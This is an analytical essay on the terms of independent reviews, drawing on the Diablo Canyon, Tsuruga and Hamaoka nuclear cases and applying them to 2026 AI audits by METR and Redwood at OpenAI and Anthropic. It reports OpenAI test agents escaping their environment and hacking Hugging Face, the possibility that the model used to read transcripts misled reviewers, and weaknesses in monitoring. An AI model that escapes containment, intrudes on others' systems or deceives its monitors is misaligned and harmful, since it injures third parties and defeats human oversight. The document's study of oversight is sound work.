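A small sample without errors is weak evidence that the rest is correct. If 5% of a contractor's calculations are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no errors. With a sample of 60, the chance falls to about 5%. If the company can decide whether to keep checking after the first error, it has an obvious reason to stop.

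PG&E could propose the reviewing companies, but it had to show that they were independent, and the NRC made the decision. California's governor and the groups opposing the licence had 15 days to comment on the companies and another 15 on the detailed plan. PG&E also had to report progress twice a month. Before the plant could run above 5% power, a staff letter sent the same day, NRC's *Diablo Canyon Unit 1* (1981), required a wider review that added non-seismic contracts, more recent contracts and PG&E's internal design work.

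Commissioner Thomas Roberts supported the verification but dissented on two points. He thought the suspension was unnecessary because PG&E had already promised in writing not to load fuel. He also argued that the NRC was abandoning its duty to judge independently by asking the plant's opponents for comments. This second objection is weak because the NRC kept the decision for itself. Outsiders also soon proved useful when the agency learned from members of Congress that PG&E had seen its reviewer's drafts.

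### Three drafts the NRC had not seen

In late September PG&E had hired an engineer, Robert Cloud, under an oral contract to look for further seismic errors. Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation, told a meeting in October that he assumed this work would be an independent audit. At a second meeting, on 3 November, Denton asked whether the NRC would get the same reports as PG&E. The company's outside lawyer, Bruce Norton, said of Cloud's report, "we do not have it," and offered to let the NRC see it first.

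PG&E had in fact received drafts on 21 October, 26 October and 6 November. Its staff commented on all three before the company sent the NRC a fourth version on 18 November. Later that month, a congressman told the NRC about an earlier draft, and on 10 December another congressman revealed that PG&E had commented on it.

Investigators took sworn testimony from 25 people for the NRC's *Special Investigation* (1982). Six PG&E employees at the November meeting had known about the drafts, and two of them recognised that Norton's statement was misleading but did not correct it. One of the two said he had been a peripheral participant and had assumed someone else would speak up. Norton testified that he learned of the drafts only in December. Before the meeting, he had asked colleagues whether "the report" was ready, and someone, probably thinking of the final version, had told him it would take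 another week or two.

PG&E's head of engineering had told senior staff not to edit Cloud's text, and most of those who commented said they only wanted it to be accurate. But some of the comments would have made the report less critical of the company. Cloud's employees testified that nobody had pressured them. A former employee who described some comments as requests for changes also said the comments had not influenced his findings.

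The NRC was partly to blame, because neither it nor PG&E had told Cloud how to handle his findings. Denton's minimum test of independence was that reviewers should not check work they were associated with, which doesn't cover who sees a draft. Cloud and PG&E both normally exchanged drafts with clients, so they did the same here. PG&E's written contract of 1 December also barred Cloud from disclosing information to third parties without permission. An executive called this a standard clause that did not apply to regulators, but the clause did not exempt them. A contract for an AI review should include an explicit exception for regulators.

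On 30 December the NRC told PG&E to list, under oath, every written comment and every oral comment it knew of. For each one, the company had to state who made it, whether it had changed the report, and why. Such a list is a good safeguard for any review, though it is much easier to keep from the start. The commissioners also discussed whether PG&E had made a material false statement and whether Cloud should remain eligible as an independent auditor, according to an NRC transcript.

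### A wider review and a staged return

The first results changed the plan for the remaining work. In autumn 1982, NRC staff warned that findings from the seismic review might affect their view of the wider second phase. A later NRC paper records that in October the staff recommended finishing parts of that phase before restoring even the low-power licence. By then, PG&E was running its own technical programme alongside the independent one.

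By September 1983 another firm, Teledyne Engineering Services, was briefing the commissioners as the independent consultant. The NRC scheduled separate meetings to hear from PG&E, its opponents and the governor (NRC, 1983). A letter from the Joint Intervenors shows that the opponents had also been able to comment in writing on the programme's final report and the staff's evaluation of it. NRC's *Diablo Canyon SSER 19* then took up the matters that the staff's evaluation had left open.

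| Stage | What PG&E could do | What the NRC dealt with first |
|---|---|---|
| Partial reinstatement, 1983 | Load fuel and run tests without starting a chain reaction | The verification programme's final report and the staff's evaluation |
| Low-power licence | Test at up to 5% of full power | An appeal board's decision of March 1984 on design quality, which favoured PG&E but set a condition for the cooling-water system |
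| Full-power licence | Operate normally | Outstanding licence conditions, seven of which grew out of concerns raised by an NRC inspector named Yin |

The NRC could accept less evidence for the first stage because a reactor that has never started a chain reaction is much less dangerous than one at full power. The NRC set up a separate group of senior engineers, including piping experts, to examine Yin's concerns. Those concerns show why the agency's own staff should keep checking after the independent reviewers have reported.

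In 1977, at PG&E's request, a construction contractor at the plant obtained an independent audit of its own work, but PG&E did not report the audit to the regulator. When opponents raised this, NRC (1984) agreed that PG&E should have reported it but judged that suspending or revoking the licence would be too extreme. At the start of any review, the commissioning body should ask for all earlier outside reviews, including those the developer never published.

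### The terms of AI reviews in 2026

AI companies have mostly invited reviewers voluntarily and negotiated the terms with them. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. METR later assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* describes the access METR received.

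| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR's research assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Six days on site, 29 July to 16 August | About 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 | None |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers | Internal research data and staff interviews |
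| Scope | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour; OpenAI set the dates | Whether progress had accelerated, and how much of this was due to AI |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Anthropic could do the same |

METR's investigation of Anthropic's four security incidents falls under a separate agreement. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, that it planned an independent review by METR. The agreement announced in September was for an initial eight weeks, with an option to continue. METR's list of publications, *Updates* (2026), runs into November and includes no findings from this investigation.

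### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

| Arrangement | What favours it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hires reviewers without approval | It is quick and costs the regulator nothing | Reviewers may want more work from the client |
| The developer hires reviewers the regulator approves, as at Diablo Canyon | The regulator can reject a poor choice | The developer still manages the contract |
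| The regulator hires reviewers and charges the developer | The reviewers answer to the regulator | The regulator needs legal power to charge, and staff who can judge candidates |
| A non-profit works unpaid, as METR does | It has no fee to lose | It depends on donors and usually on the developer's invitation |

The third arrangement is best when the regulator suspects the developer has hidden something. For a routine check, the regulator probably only needs to approve the developer's choice of auditor. Illinois's annual audits will have weaker protection, since developers will choose their own auditors.

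Unpaid reviewers can still have incentives to please the developer. METR acknowledged that it relies on strong relationships with companies and knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators again. This affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A regulator with the power to order reviews would remove much of that pressure, because reviewers' access would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill.

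Some critics object to METR itself. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, points out that METR grew out of an organisation led by a former housemate of Anthropic's chief executive. Such ties belong in a public declaration of interests, but they aren't evidence that METR softened its findings. Its October review of Anthropic's risk report was severe, which is some evidence that it didn't. The field is also small, so a regulator that excluded everyone with friends at a leading developer might have few qualified people left.

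### Access to evidence and staff

Reviewers who work only from material the developer selects may miss evidence the developer didn't recognise as important. METR and Redwood started their review at OpenAI with about 285 transcripts that the company had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

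The reviewers tested the result by taking 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the agent action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. They could do this because the board gave them a second source, so a commissioning body should ask for at least two independent records of the same events wherever they exist.

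OpenAI deserves credit for providing the wider data, but the reviewers could only request it. They had no direct access to the company's infrastructure and could not run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and withdrawn it from its own researchers. A regulator should have reviewers write the searches and watch the developer's staff run them. If a model is too dangerous for normal use, the reviewers could specify experiments for a small team to run in isolation.

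Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the attack, to read them. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was examining, and could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the reviewers. A regulator could repeat part of the analysis with a model from another developer. Running an open-weight model on the regulator's own machines would avoid sending the first developer's secrets to a competitor, though that model might be less capable.

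Reviewers need access to staff as much as to data. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic said its employees should share information with METR under their October access agreement, except in certain categories, including model architectures (the internal designs of models), which the company considers especially likely to leak.

Anthropic's concern is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But a model's architecture can determine whether people can follow its reasoning, so withholding it entirely may prevent reviewers from answering a safety question. One or two reviewers could examine architectures on the developer's premises without taking copies.

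### Power to widen the review

A narrow scope helps reviewers finish quickly. METR and Redwood could answer questions about the agents' behaviour within weeks partly because they didn't have to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI also ended the period under review on 13 July, the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, although agents went on compromising OpenAI's systems after that. The scope also excluded the use of unauthorised message boards in training since May.

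METR stated these limits, but retellings can easily omit them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both gave the permitted period as 7 to 13 July. The full report gives 26 June to 13 July and explains that nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. A regulator should print the terms at the front of the report and list what the reviewers did not examine.

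A commenter on a LessWrong post of the same report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. METR has also asked for more than it received. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse training data.

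With unlimited scope, however, reviewers may spend months on side issues, and the developer can't plan around them. The NRC found a good compromise at Diablo Canyon. It began with a defined body of work, required criteria for enlarging the sample and kept the power to add requirements. An AI regulator could start with one incident and extend the review if the same behaviour appears earlier, on another model or in another company's systems. Reviewers should be able to trigger an extension without the developer's consent by showing that one of these conditions has been met.

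### Drafts and the developer's comments

Letting a developer comment on a draft can prevent mistakes. One PG&E engineer described a passage in Cloud's report stating that PG&E had given equipment suppliers no design information for a particular structure. The passage looked damaging, but the next page explained that PG&E had tested the relevant equipment itself. Such comments are useful, but a regulator that receives only the revised text can't distinguish them from requests to soften a finding.

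The best default is to send the draft to the regulator and the developer at the same time, and to require all comments in writing. The regulator should see it first only if early notice might lead someone to destroy evidence or influence witnesses. Reviewers should record how they responded to each comment, as the NRC later made PG&E do.

An outside reviewer can also make changes to a report visible by publishing more than one review. METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences between the reviews. METR (2026) also published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and recommended the original because it covered the report as METR had first received it. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic made any revisions.

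METR's work at OpenAI was less transparent in this respect. METR disclosed that it had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of its report after comments from the company. This disclosure is much better than PG&E's denial that it had a report at all. Still, changes of this kind caused suspicion at Diablo Canyon, and a regulator should receive the earlier versions. METR also didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, so it couldn't point out contradictions beforehand. The worked audit examines what the reviewers' findings changed in OpenAI's account.

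### Redactions and METR's findings on Anthropic

OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report had contained more than 100. The reviewers paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as such. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Redactions did more damage in METR's work on Anthropic. In October, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's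 methods would detect a higher risk. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view, even if every sentence in it was true. A reviewer's agreement with a developer's conclusion is also a poor measure of the report's quality. If the risk is low mainly because current models can't do enough damage, the same evidence may be inadequate for the next model.

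On 5 November METR published its review of the section on automated research, concluding that Anthropic had understated how much its progress was accelerating. In a separate assessment, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Based on the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. METR's findings may have prompted this, although Anthropic had already promised to publish its own analysis.

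Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its redaction statement, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, and it included a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risk.

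A good argument against publishing evidence doesn't justify withholding it from a regulator. The reviewers should give the regulator an unredacted report and let it decide disputes over the public version. The developer would propose each redaction with a reason, and the reviewers would state whether the remaining text gives a fair impression. If it doesn't, they should be free to say in which direction it misleads.

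### Publication and time limits

The developer shouldn't control when the report appears. A fixed publication date prevents the developer from delaying bad news until after a product launch, though a short extension can protect a system while engineers repair a flaw. The public report should also name the people or organisations that chose the reviewers and set the terms of the review.

If a review is due within days, reviewers can collect evidence while staff still remember events and a dangerous model may still be in use. A longer review can find causes, but Diablo Canyon's took nearly two years to reach even partial reinstatement. The OpenAI investigation was planned to last two days, and the later visits substantially changed the report. A regulator could require an interim report, marked as provisional, after two or three weeks and set the final deadline once reviewers know how much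 evidence there is. METR and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, which suggests a useful technical review need not take months.

### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI had been looking for the source of a September article about the design of its Astra model. The company suspected the three of passing architectural details to Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face review.

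OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI dismissed the three about a week later. In its first statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In a later statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI described a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed, denied firing them for raising safety concerns, and promised to continue working with outside assessors.

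Korbak gave a different account in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but had given no examples and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. Scripps News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

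The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI hasn't published details of the misconduct it alleges, and the use of disappearing messages may have destroyed evidence that could have cleared the researchers or supported the company. It is also unclear how many of the messages concerned the Hugging Face review, which had ended in August. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also sent staff an internal memo. An investigator should compare the memo with the public statements and ask for the evidence the company had when it made the decision.

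The dismissals can discourage employees from cooperating even if OpenAI was right. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". An employee who hears only that a colleague was fired over contact with reviewers can't know which conversations are safe.

A commissioning body can reduce this uncertainty before the first interview. It should name the reviewers, give every employee written permission to talk to them about matters within the review's scope, and provide a channel that the developer can't read, so that nobody needs a private app. The channel should keep all messages so that the regulator can investigate a suspected leak. If the developer wants to discipline someone who has spoken to the reviewers, it should first give the regulator its reasons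 and evidence, though it could still suspend that person's access immediately to protect secrets. This requirement should last for at least a year after the review, because OpenAI dismissed the three researchers more than a month after METR and Redwood had published their report.

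## Deciding whether an application built on corrected data can go on

An independent review can take months, and the company may have an application pending that depends on the doubtful data. The regulator then has to decide whether to keep working on the application before it knows how bad the data is. It has five main responses, which it can combine.

| Response | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
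| Accept the correction and carry on | The company has explained the error, and staff can check the new figure against original records | Other errors with the same cause may remain |
| Pause the review | Staff can't tell which data to trust | Delay, which some applicants won't mind |
| Inspect the applicant's data controls | Errors keep turning up in different parts of the work | Good controls don't repair data the company has already filed |
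| Require one complete replacement filing | No single document gives the company's current case | Months of rewriting, then a second full reading |
| Reject the application | The evidence doesn't meet the standard, or nobody can make it trustworthy | The applicant has to start again |

Most corrections need only the first response. Chubu Electric's *浜岡原子力発電所4号炉保安規定変更認可申請書類の品質確保について* (2023) is an ordinary example, concerning errors the Japanese utility had made in an application for unit 4 of its Hamaoka nuclear plant. It covers the errors, the process that produced them, their causes, the corrective action and how to apply the lessons elsewhere.

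It went to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which replaced NISA in 2012. In April 2023, the date of the paper, the NRA was also reviewing earthquake data that Chubu Electric had manipulated for the same plant. An orderly correction in one application is therefore poor evidence that the company's other applications are sound.

### The rewritten borehole logs at Tsuruga

Japan Atomic Power Company applied in November 2015 to restart unit 2 of its Tsuruga plant. Standards announced in 2013 prohibit reactor buildings above an active fault, which S&P Global (2024) describes as one where an earthquake has occurred in the past 130,000 years. According to World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules*, expert panels had concluded in May 2013 and March 2015 that an active fault lay under the building. The company disagreed, and had to overcome that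 conclusion for its application to succeed.

Part of its evidence came from boreholes, where geologists drill out a column of rock and soil and log the material at each depth. Jiji Press' *提出データに一部書き換え 敦賀原発、日本原電が陳謝* reported that the company had deleted and rewritten parts of the original data without explanation in documents submitted on 7 February 2020. The changes were discovered because the previous version contained different descriptions. RNA News (2022) reported 80 rewritten places and many other errors. Japan Today's *Watchdog halts Tsuruga nuclear safety assessment after data tampering* (2021) reported that the changes made the fault look less active.

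A company may have good reason to reinterpret a sample, for example if a laboratory sees something under a microscope that differs from what a geologist described by eye. But the log records what someone observed, so the new result belongs beside the old one, with the date and the reason for the change.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | The NRA challenged the company over the rewritten logs |
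| December 2020 | Inspectors spent two days at the company's head office |
| August 2021 | The NRA suspended the review until the company improved its data management |
| October 2022 | NRA staff reported on their inspection, and the review later resumed |
| December 2022 | With more errors known, the NRA's chairman warned that the review might end |
| April 2023 | The NRA halted the review again and told the company to file a corrected application by 31 August |
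| August 2023 | The company filed it |
| July 2024 | The review team concluded that it could not rule out an active fault |
| November 2024 | The NRA formally rejected the application |

The Mainichi's *Japanese nuclear power firm inspected following mass data alterations* (2020) called the head-office inspection rare for a problem in a safety review. The inspection gave the NRA access to internal documents and staff, which it needed because it could not tell from the filings why the logs had changed.

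The August 2021 suspension came with two conditions, which the NRA's secretariat (原子力規制庁) set out in *日本原子力発電株式会社敦賀発電所２号機ボーリング柱状図データ書換えに係る原子力規制検査の結果及び今後の対応* (2022). The company had to make its survey data traceable and, where it presented results from several survey methods, state the basis for its judgement. These are good conditions for ending a pause, because the company knows what to fix and inspectors can check whether it has.

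The inspection and the demand for a corrected application were still not enough. The inspection tested how the company prepared its documents, and a company can improve that process while old errors remain in its application. The demand addressed those errors, but it came more than three years after the NRA found the rewritten logs.

### Why the NRA rejected Tsuruga

According to NEI Magazine, the NRA rejected the application because it could not rule out a connection between a fault under the reactor building and the active "K Fault" about 300 metres to the north. The NRA published a draft decision in August 2024 and, according to Argus' *Japan’s NRA rejects restart for Tsuruga No.2 reactor*, took technical and scientific comments for 30 days. The final decision on 13 November was the NRA's first rejection of a restart.

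The rewritten logs and the fault are separate issues, though they are easy to confuse because the logs were evidence about the fault. The quality of a company's records doesn't determine whether its reactor is on a safe site. The panels had found an active fault before the company applied, so their conclusion can't have depended on the rewriting.

The company can repair its record-keeping, but better records won't help unless they show that the fault is inactive or doesn't reach the reactor. It said it would do more research and add to its evidence. Kamisawa, in *Denial of Approval to Restart due to Active Fault*, described Tsuruga 2 as a reactor with no prospect of operating.

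A decision based on the fault is also easier to defend, because it would stand even if the company later proved that its staff had rewritten the logs innocently. If the NRA had rejected the application for bad record-keeping alone, it would have left the safety question unresolved, and the company could have reapplied with better records.

The bad data did delay everyone. Four years and nine months passed between the discovery and the rejection. The NRA had good reason to pause, because it needed reliable logs to judge the company's case, but it probably should have demanded a corrected application much earlier. The review team reached its conclusion less than 11 months after receiving one, although it also benefited from years of earlier work.

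### Replacement filings and patches

Suppose a company has corrected its application five times, each time with a separate document. To find its current position on one claim, a reader may have to check the original and all five corrections, and any of the 15 pairs among those six documents could conflict. A correction may also change a figure in one chapter but leave unchanged a conclusion in another chapter that was based on the old figure.

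A single replacement filing gives the reader one current text and requires the company to make the chapters consistent with each other. The regulator should also require a list of changes, with the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each. This would give the reader more information than the margin lines in American nuclear event reports, which show only where the text changed.

Staff can check the list of changes by using software to compare the old and new filings. Any difference missing from the list is an undeclared edit that the company must explain. With such a list in February 2020, the NRA would have seen all 80 changes to the Tsuruga logs or had proof that the company left them out.

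Replacement is slow because engineers have to recheck work that may have been correct and the regulator's staff have to read everything again. At Tsuruga, the company had more than four months to prepare its corrected application. A patch is better for a single wrong figure that doesn't affect other chapters.

A clean new filing can erase useful history, so the regulator should keep the old filing and every correction, and carry the claim numbers from its register over to the new filing. It should check deletions especially closely, because a company can use a rewrite to drop an awkward result along with the errors.

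A replacement filing can be complete and consistent but still rest on the same invented data, so the regulator may have to inspect the underlying records before it asks for a new filing. That inspection can be hard, as the Hamaoka case shows.

### The seismic data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric applied to restart Hamaoka's unit 4 in February 2014 and unit 3 in June 2015. A huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough is expected in the plant's area, so much of the review concerned the "design basis ground motion", the strongest shaking engineers must design for. The NRA broadly approved the company's assessment in September 2023, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026).

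The company had told the NRA that it produced 20 sets of seismic waves under different calculation conditions and used the one closest to the average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), a committee of outside lawyers found that employees instead picked the wave they wanted, then selected the other 19 so that their choice would look closest to the average. NEI Magazine reports that the company had asked a contractor to choose favourable data from more than 1,000 candidates, and that some cases involved nearly 30,000.

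If the NRA had checked only the 20 waves, the calculation would have looked correct, because the evidence of manipulation was in the waves the company left out. The chance that 20 waves drawn at random from a large pool all come from the weaker half is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million, but someone free to choose from 1,000 waves has about 500 weak ones available. An auditor who sees a result described as average or representative should ask how many results the company produced and request all of them. The same applies when a developer tests an AI model many times and reports a "typical" run.

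Comparing successive filings probably wouldn't have exposed the method either, unless the company had changed its description. The NRA learned of it from a whistleblower in February 2025, through a reporting system under Japan's nuclear reactor law, as Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* reports. Whistleblowers had raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, but senior management dismissed those concerns, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

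### How the NRA responded to Hamaoka

NRA officials began interviewing Chubu Electric in May 2025. AP (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the falsification in mid-December and that the NRA then suspended the review. The company made the matter public on 5 January 2026.

On 14 January the NRA issued a formal order, 原子力規制委員会's *核原料物質、核燃料物質及び原子炉の規制に関する法律第６７条第１項の規定に基づく報告の徴収について* (2026), requiring Chubu Electric to report on the first of five items by 31 March and on the others as soon as it had the answers. Kim, in *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report*, reports that the NRA agreed to inspect the company and kept the review on hold because the supporting documents had lost credibility. The commissioners also discussed refusing the restart and revoking the plant's installation permit, according to The Star's *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts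 probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud* (2026).

It was reasonable for the NRA to investigate before choosing between those penalties. All of Hamaoka's reactors had been off since 2011, so the delay exposed the public to no extra danger from a running reactor.

The NRA was less successful at protecting the evidence. In July 2026 its secretariat reported that after the interviews began, the company had collected data after the fact or overwritten existing data to defend its selections. Jiji Press' *中部電、不正隠しか* gives the number as 69 of the 225 cases under investigation. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he suspected a cover-up. The NRA had begun inspecting the company's headquarters only in late January 2026, about eight months after the first interview. A regulator that receives a credible tip should copy the original data before it starts asking questions, or at the same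 time.

The lawyers' committee reported in September that at least 208 of the 225 assessments involved improper conduct such as false explanations or concealment. It couldn't judge the other 17 because too few records survived. It also found that some departments had felt pressure from senior management over delays to the restart.

Chubu Electric withdrew both applications on 25 September. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications* reported that this was the first time a company had withdrawn a safety-review application because of misconduct. The president and chairman resigned at the end of the month. According to Jiji Press' *浜岡３、４号機の審査申請取り下げ*, the company doesn't plan to decommission the two reactors and intends to apply again.

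A new application would restart the review, including the parts the NRA had already approved. The delay could also shorten the reactors' operating lives, according to Jiji Press' *中部電、さらなる困難直面*, because Japanese law lets operators add time spent in review to a reactor's 60-year limit, but not time lost through their own fault. Unit 3 is already 39 years old and unit 4 is 33.

### Where the Hamaoka case stands

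The investigation continued after the withdrawal ended the application. In early December 2026, NRA staff judged that the falsification had broken safety-management rules and put it in the most serious of four categories. 西部网's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026) describes this as a preliminary assessment that still had to go to the commissioners. A penalty was likely before the end of the year, according to 张 (2026).

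The industry ministry separately ordered the company to improve its operations on 6 November, as The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations* reports. On 26 November the company submitted a plan covering several scandals, including overcharging for electricity. Jiji Press' *中部電、勝野氏ら元役員７人処分* reports that the company traces the scandals to a common cause, which is that staff who found errors put consistency with existing plans ahead of correcting them. If that is right, new rules that cover only seismic data won't solve the problem.

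Residents who had sued in 2011 to keep the plant closed lost their case on 27 October, partly because of the fraud. According to Jiji Press' *浜岡差し止め、訴えを却下*, the court held that the plant now had almost no prospect of passing the review, so there was nothing to rule on. But it ordered the company to pay half the legal costs. The residents' lawyer accused the court of abandoning its role and said they would appeal.

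The NRA's own methods are also in question. In January, the governor of Shizuoka asked the NRA to prevent a recurrence, including by reconsidering how it conducts reviews (鈴木, 2026, *中部電力株式会社による不正行為に係る申し入れ*). In November, a Communist member of parliament asked the NRA to run its own analysis of the earthquake data, and it declined, according to the party's newspaper (しんぶん赤旗, 2026, *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定*).

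A regulator could repeat a few important calculations without the far larger staff it would need to repeat every calculation in every application. This might have worked here, because if the NRA had generated its own 20 waves by the method the company described, it would probably have got stronger shaking than the company reported.

### Responses available to AI regulators

Pausing the review was safe at Tsuruga and Hamaoka because the reactors were already off. When the FDA stops reviewing applications, the pause works for a similar reason, since a company can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it. But a frontier model is often in use by the time its developer corrects the safety report. If the regulator stops reading the report, customers keep using the model and the developer has no reason to hurry.

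The NRA could keep Tsuruga 2 closed because it couldn't rule out an active fault. An AI regulator that can't rule out a danger usually has no licence to refuse, so the model stays on sale unless the regulator can use some other power. The disclosure statement that New York will require from large developers can't replace a licence, because it doesn't cover safety.

| Response | Legal power | Effect on the model | Main weakness |
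|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to rely on the disclosure | Usually no special power needed | None directly | The developer can ignore it |
| Order a restated report | Available in the EU; no express power in the three American state laws | None until someone acts on the new report | The developer may repeat the same unreliable evidence |
| Restrict deployment | Available in the EU | Limits or stops its use | Customers lose a service, perhaps because of a harmless error |

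A regulator can refuse to rely on a disclosure by publishing a notice that names the document, the version and the doubtful claims. It then treats those claims as unproven in its own decisions, including any earlier decision that an incident was not reportable. The notice has more effect if others follow it, for example if government agencies won't buy the model until they see new test results. The regulator should let the developer respond before it publishes the notice, unless the danger is urgent, and should withdraw the notice once it has checked the corrected claims.

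An order for a restated report is the nearest equivalent to the NRA's 2023 demand. The European Commission can get a restated report by using its power to request information. In California, the attorney general might obtain one as part of a settlement over a false statement, but the regulator can't demand one under SB 53.

The deadline would have to be much shorter than at Tsuruga, because a developer given more than four months might have replaced the model before the report arrived. Thirty days seems reasonable for a system card, with an earlier deadline for any claim about a safeguard that customers depend on. The developer should keep the old versions online with a warning and send the regulator all the test runs, including those it didn't publish.

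Restricting deployment is the strongest response. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is necessary and appropriate, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The restriction should be limited to the uses that the claim in doubt covers. If a developer can no longer support the results of its tests of safeguards against biological weapons, the Commission could ask it to block detailed biology requests and leave the rest of the service running.

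As at Tsuruga, the regulator should assess the accuracy of the records separately from the danger. The accuracy of a system card does not establish whether the model is safe enough to sell. Bad records can justify a temporary restriction if they are the only evidence that a serious risk is under control. To keep the restriction in place, the regulator should have to make its own finding about the risk, based on new tests or an independent review.

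The order should also state what the developer must do to end the restriction, as the NRA did in August 2021. In the meantime, the developer could move customers to an older model whose safety tests are still reliable.

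## A worked audit: OpenAI's statements from July to autumn 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face and several other organisations. OpenAI revised its account several times over the following months, and outsiders uncovered two earlier episodes that it had not disclosed. An auditor has to judge whether OpenAI made these revisions as its investigation found new facts or was gradually releasing what it already knew.

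Most entries in the register's duty column would be "none" or "disputed", because California officials thought the break-in fell below SB 53's threshold and lawyers disagree about the EU's AI Act.

### The sequence of statements

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | What they made public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models were responsible; findings preliminary |
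| 28 July | OpenAI | The models had used accounts on four other services; nothing else it had found was as severe or as large |
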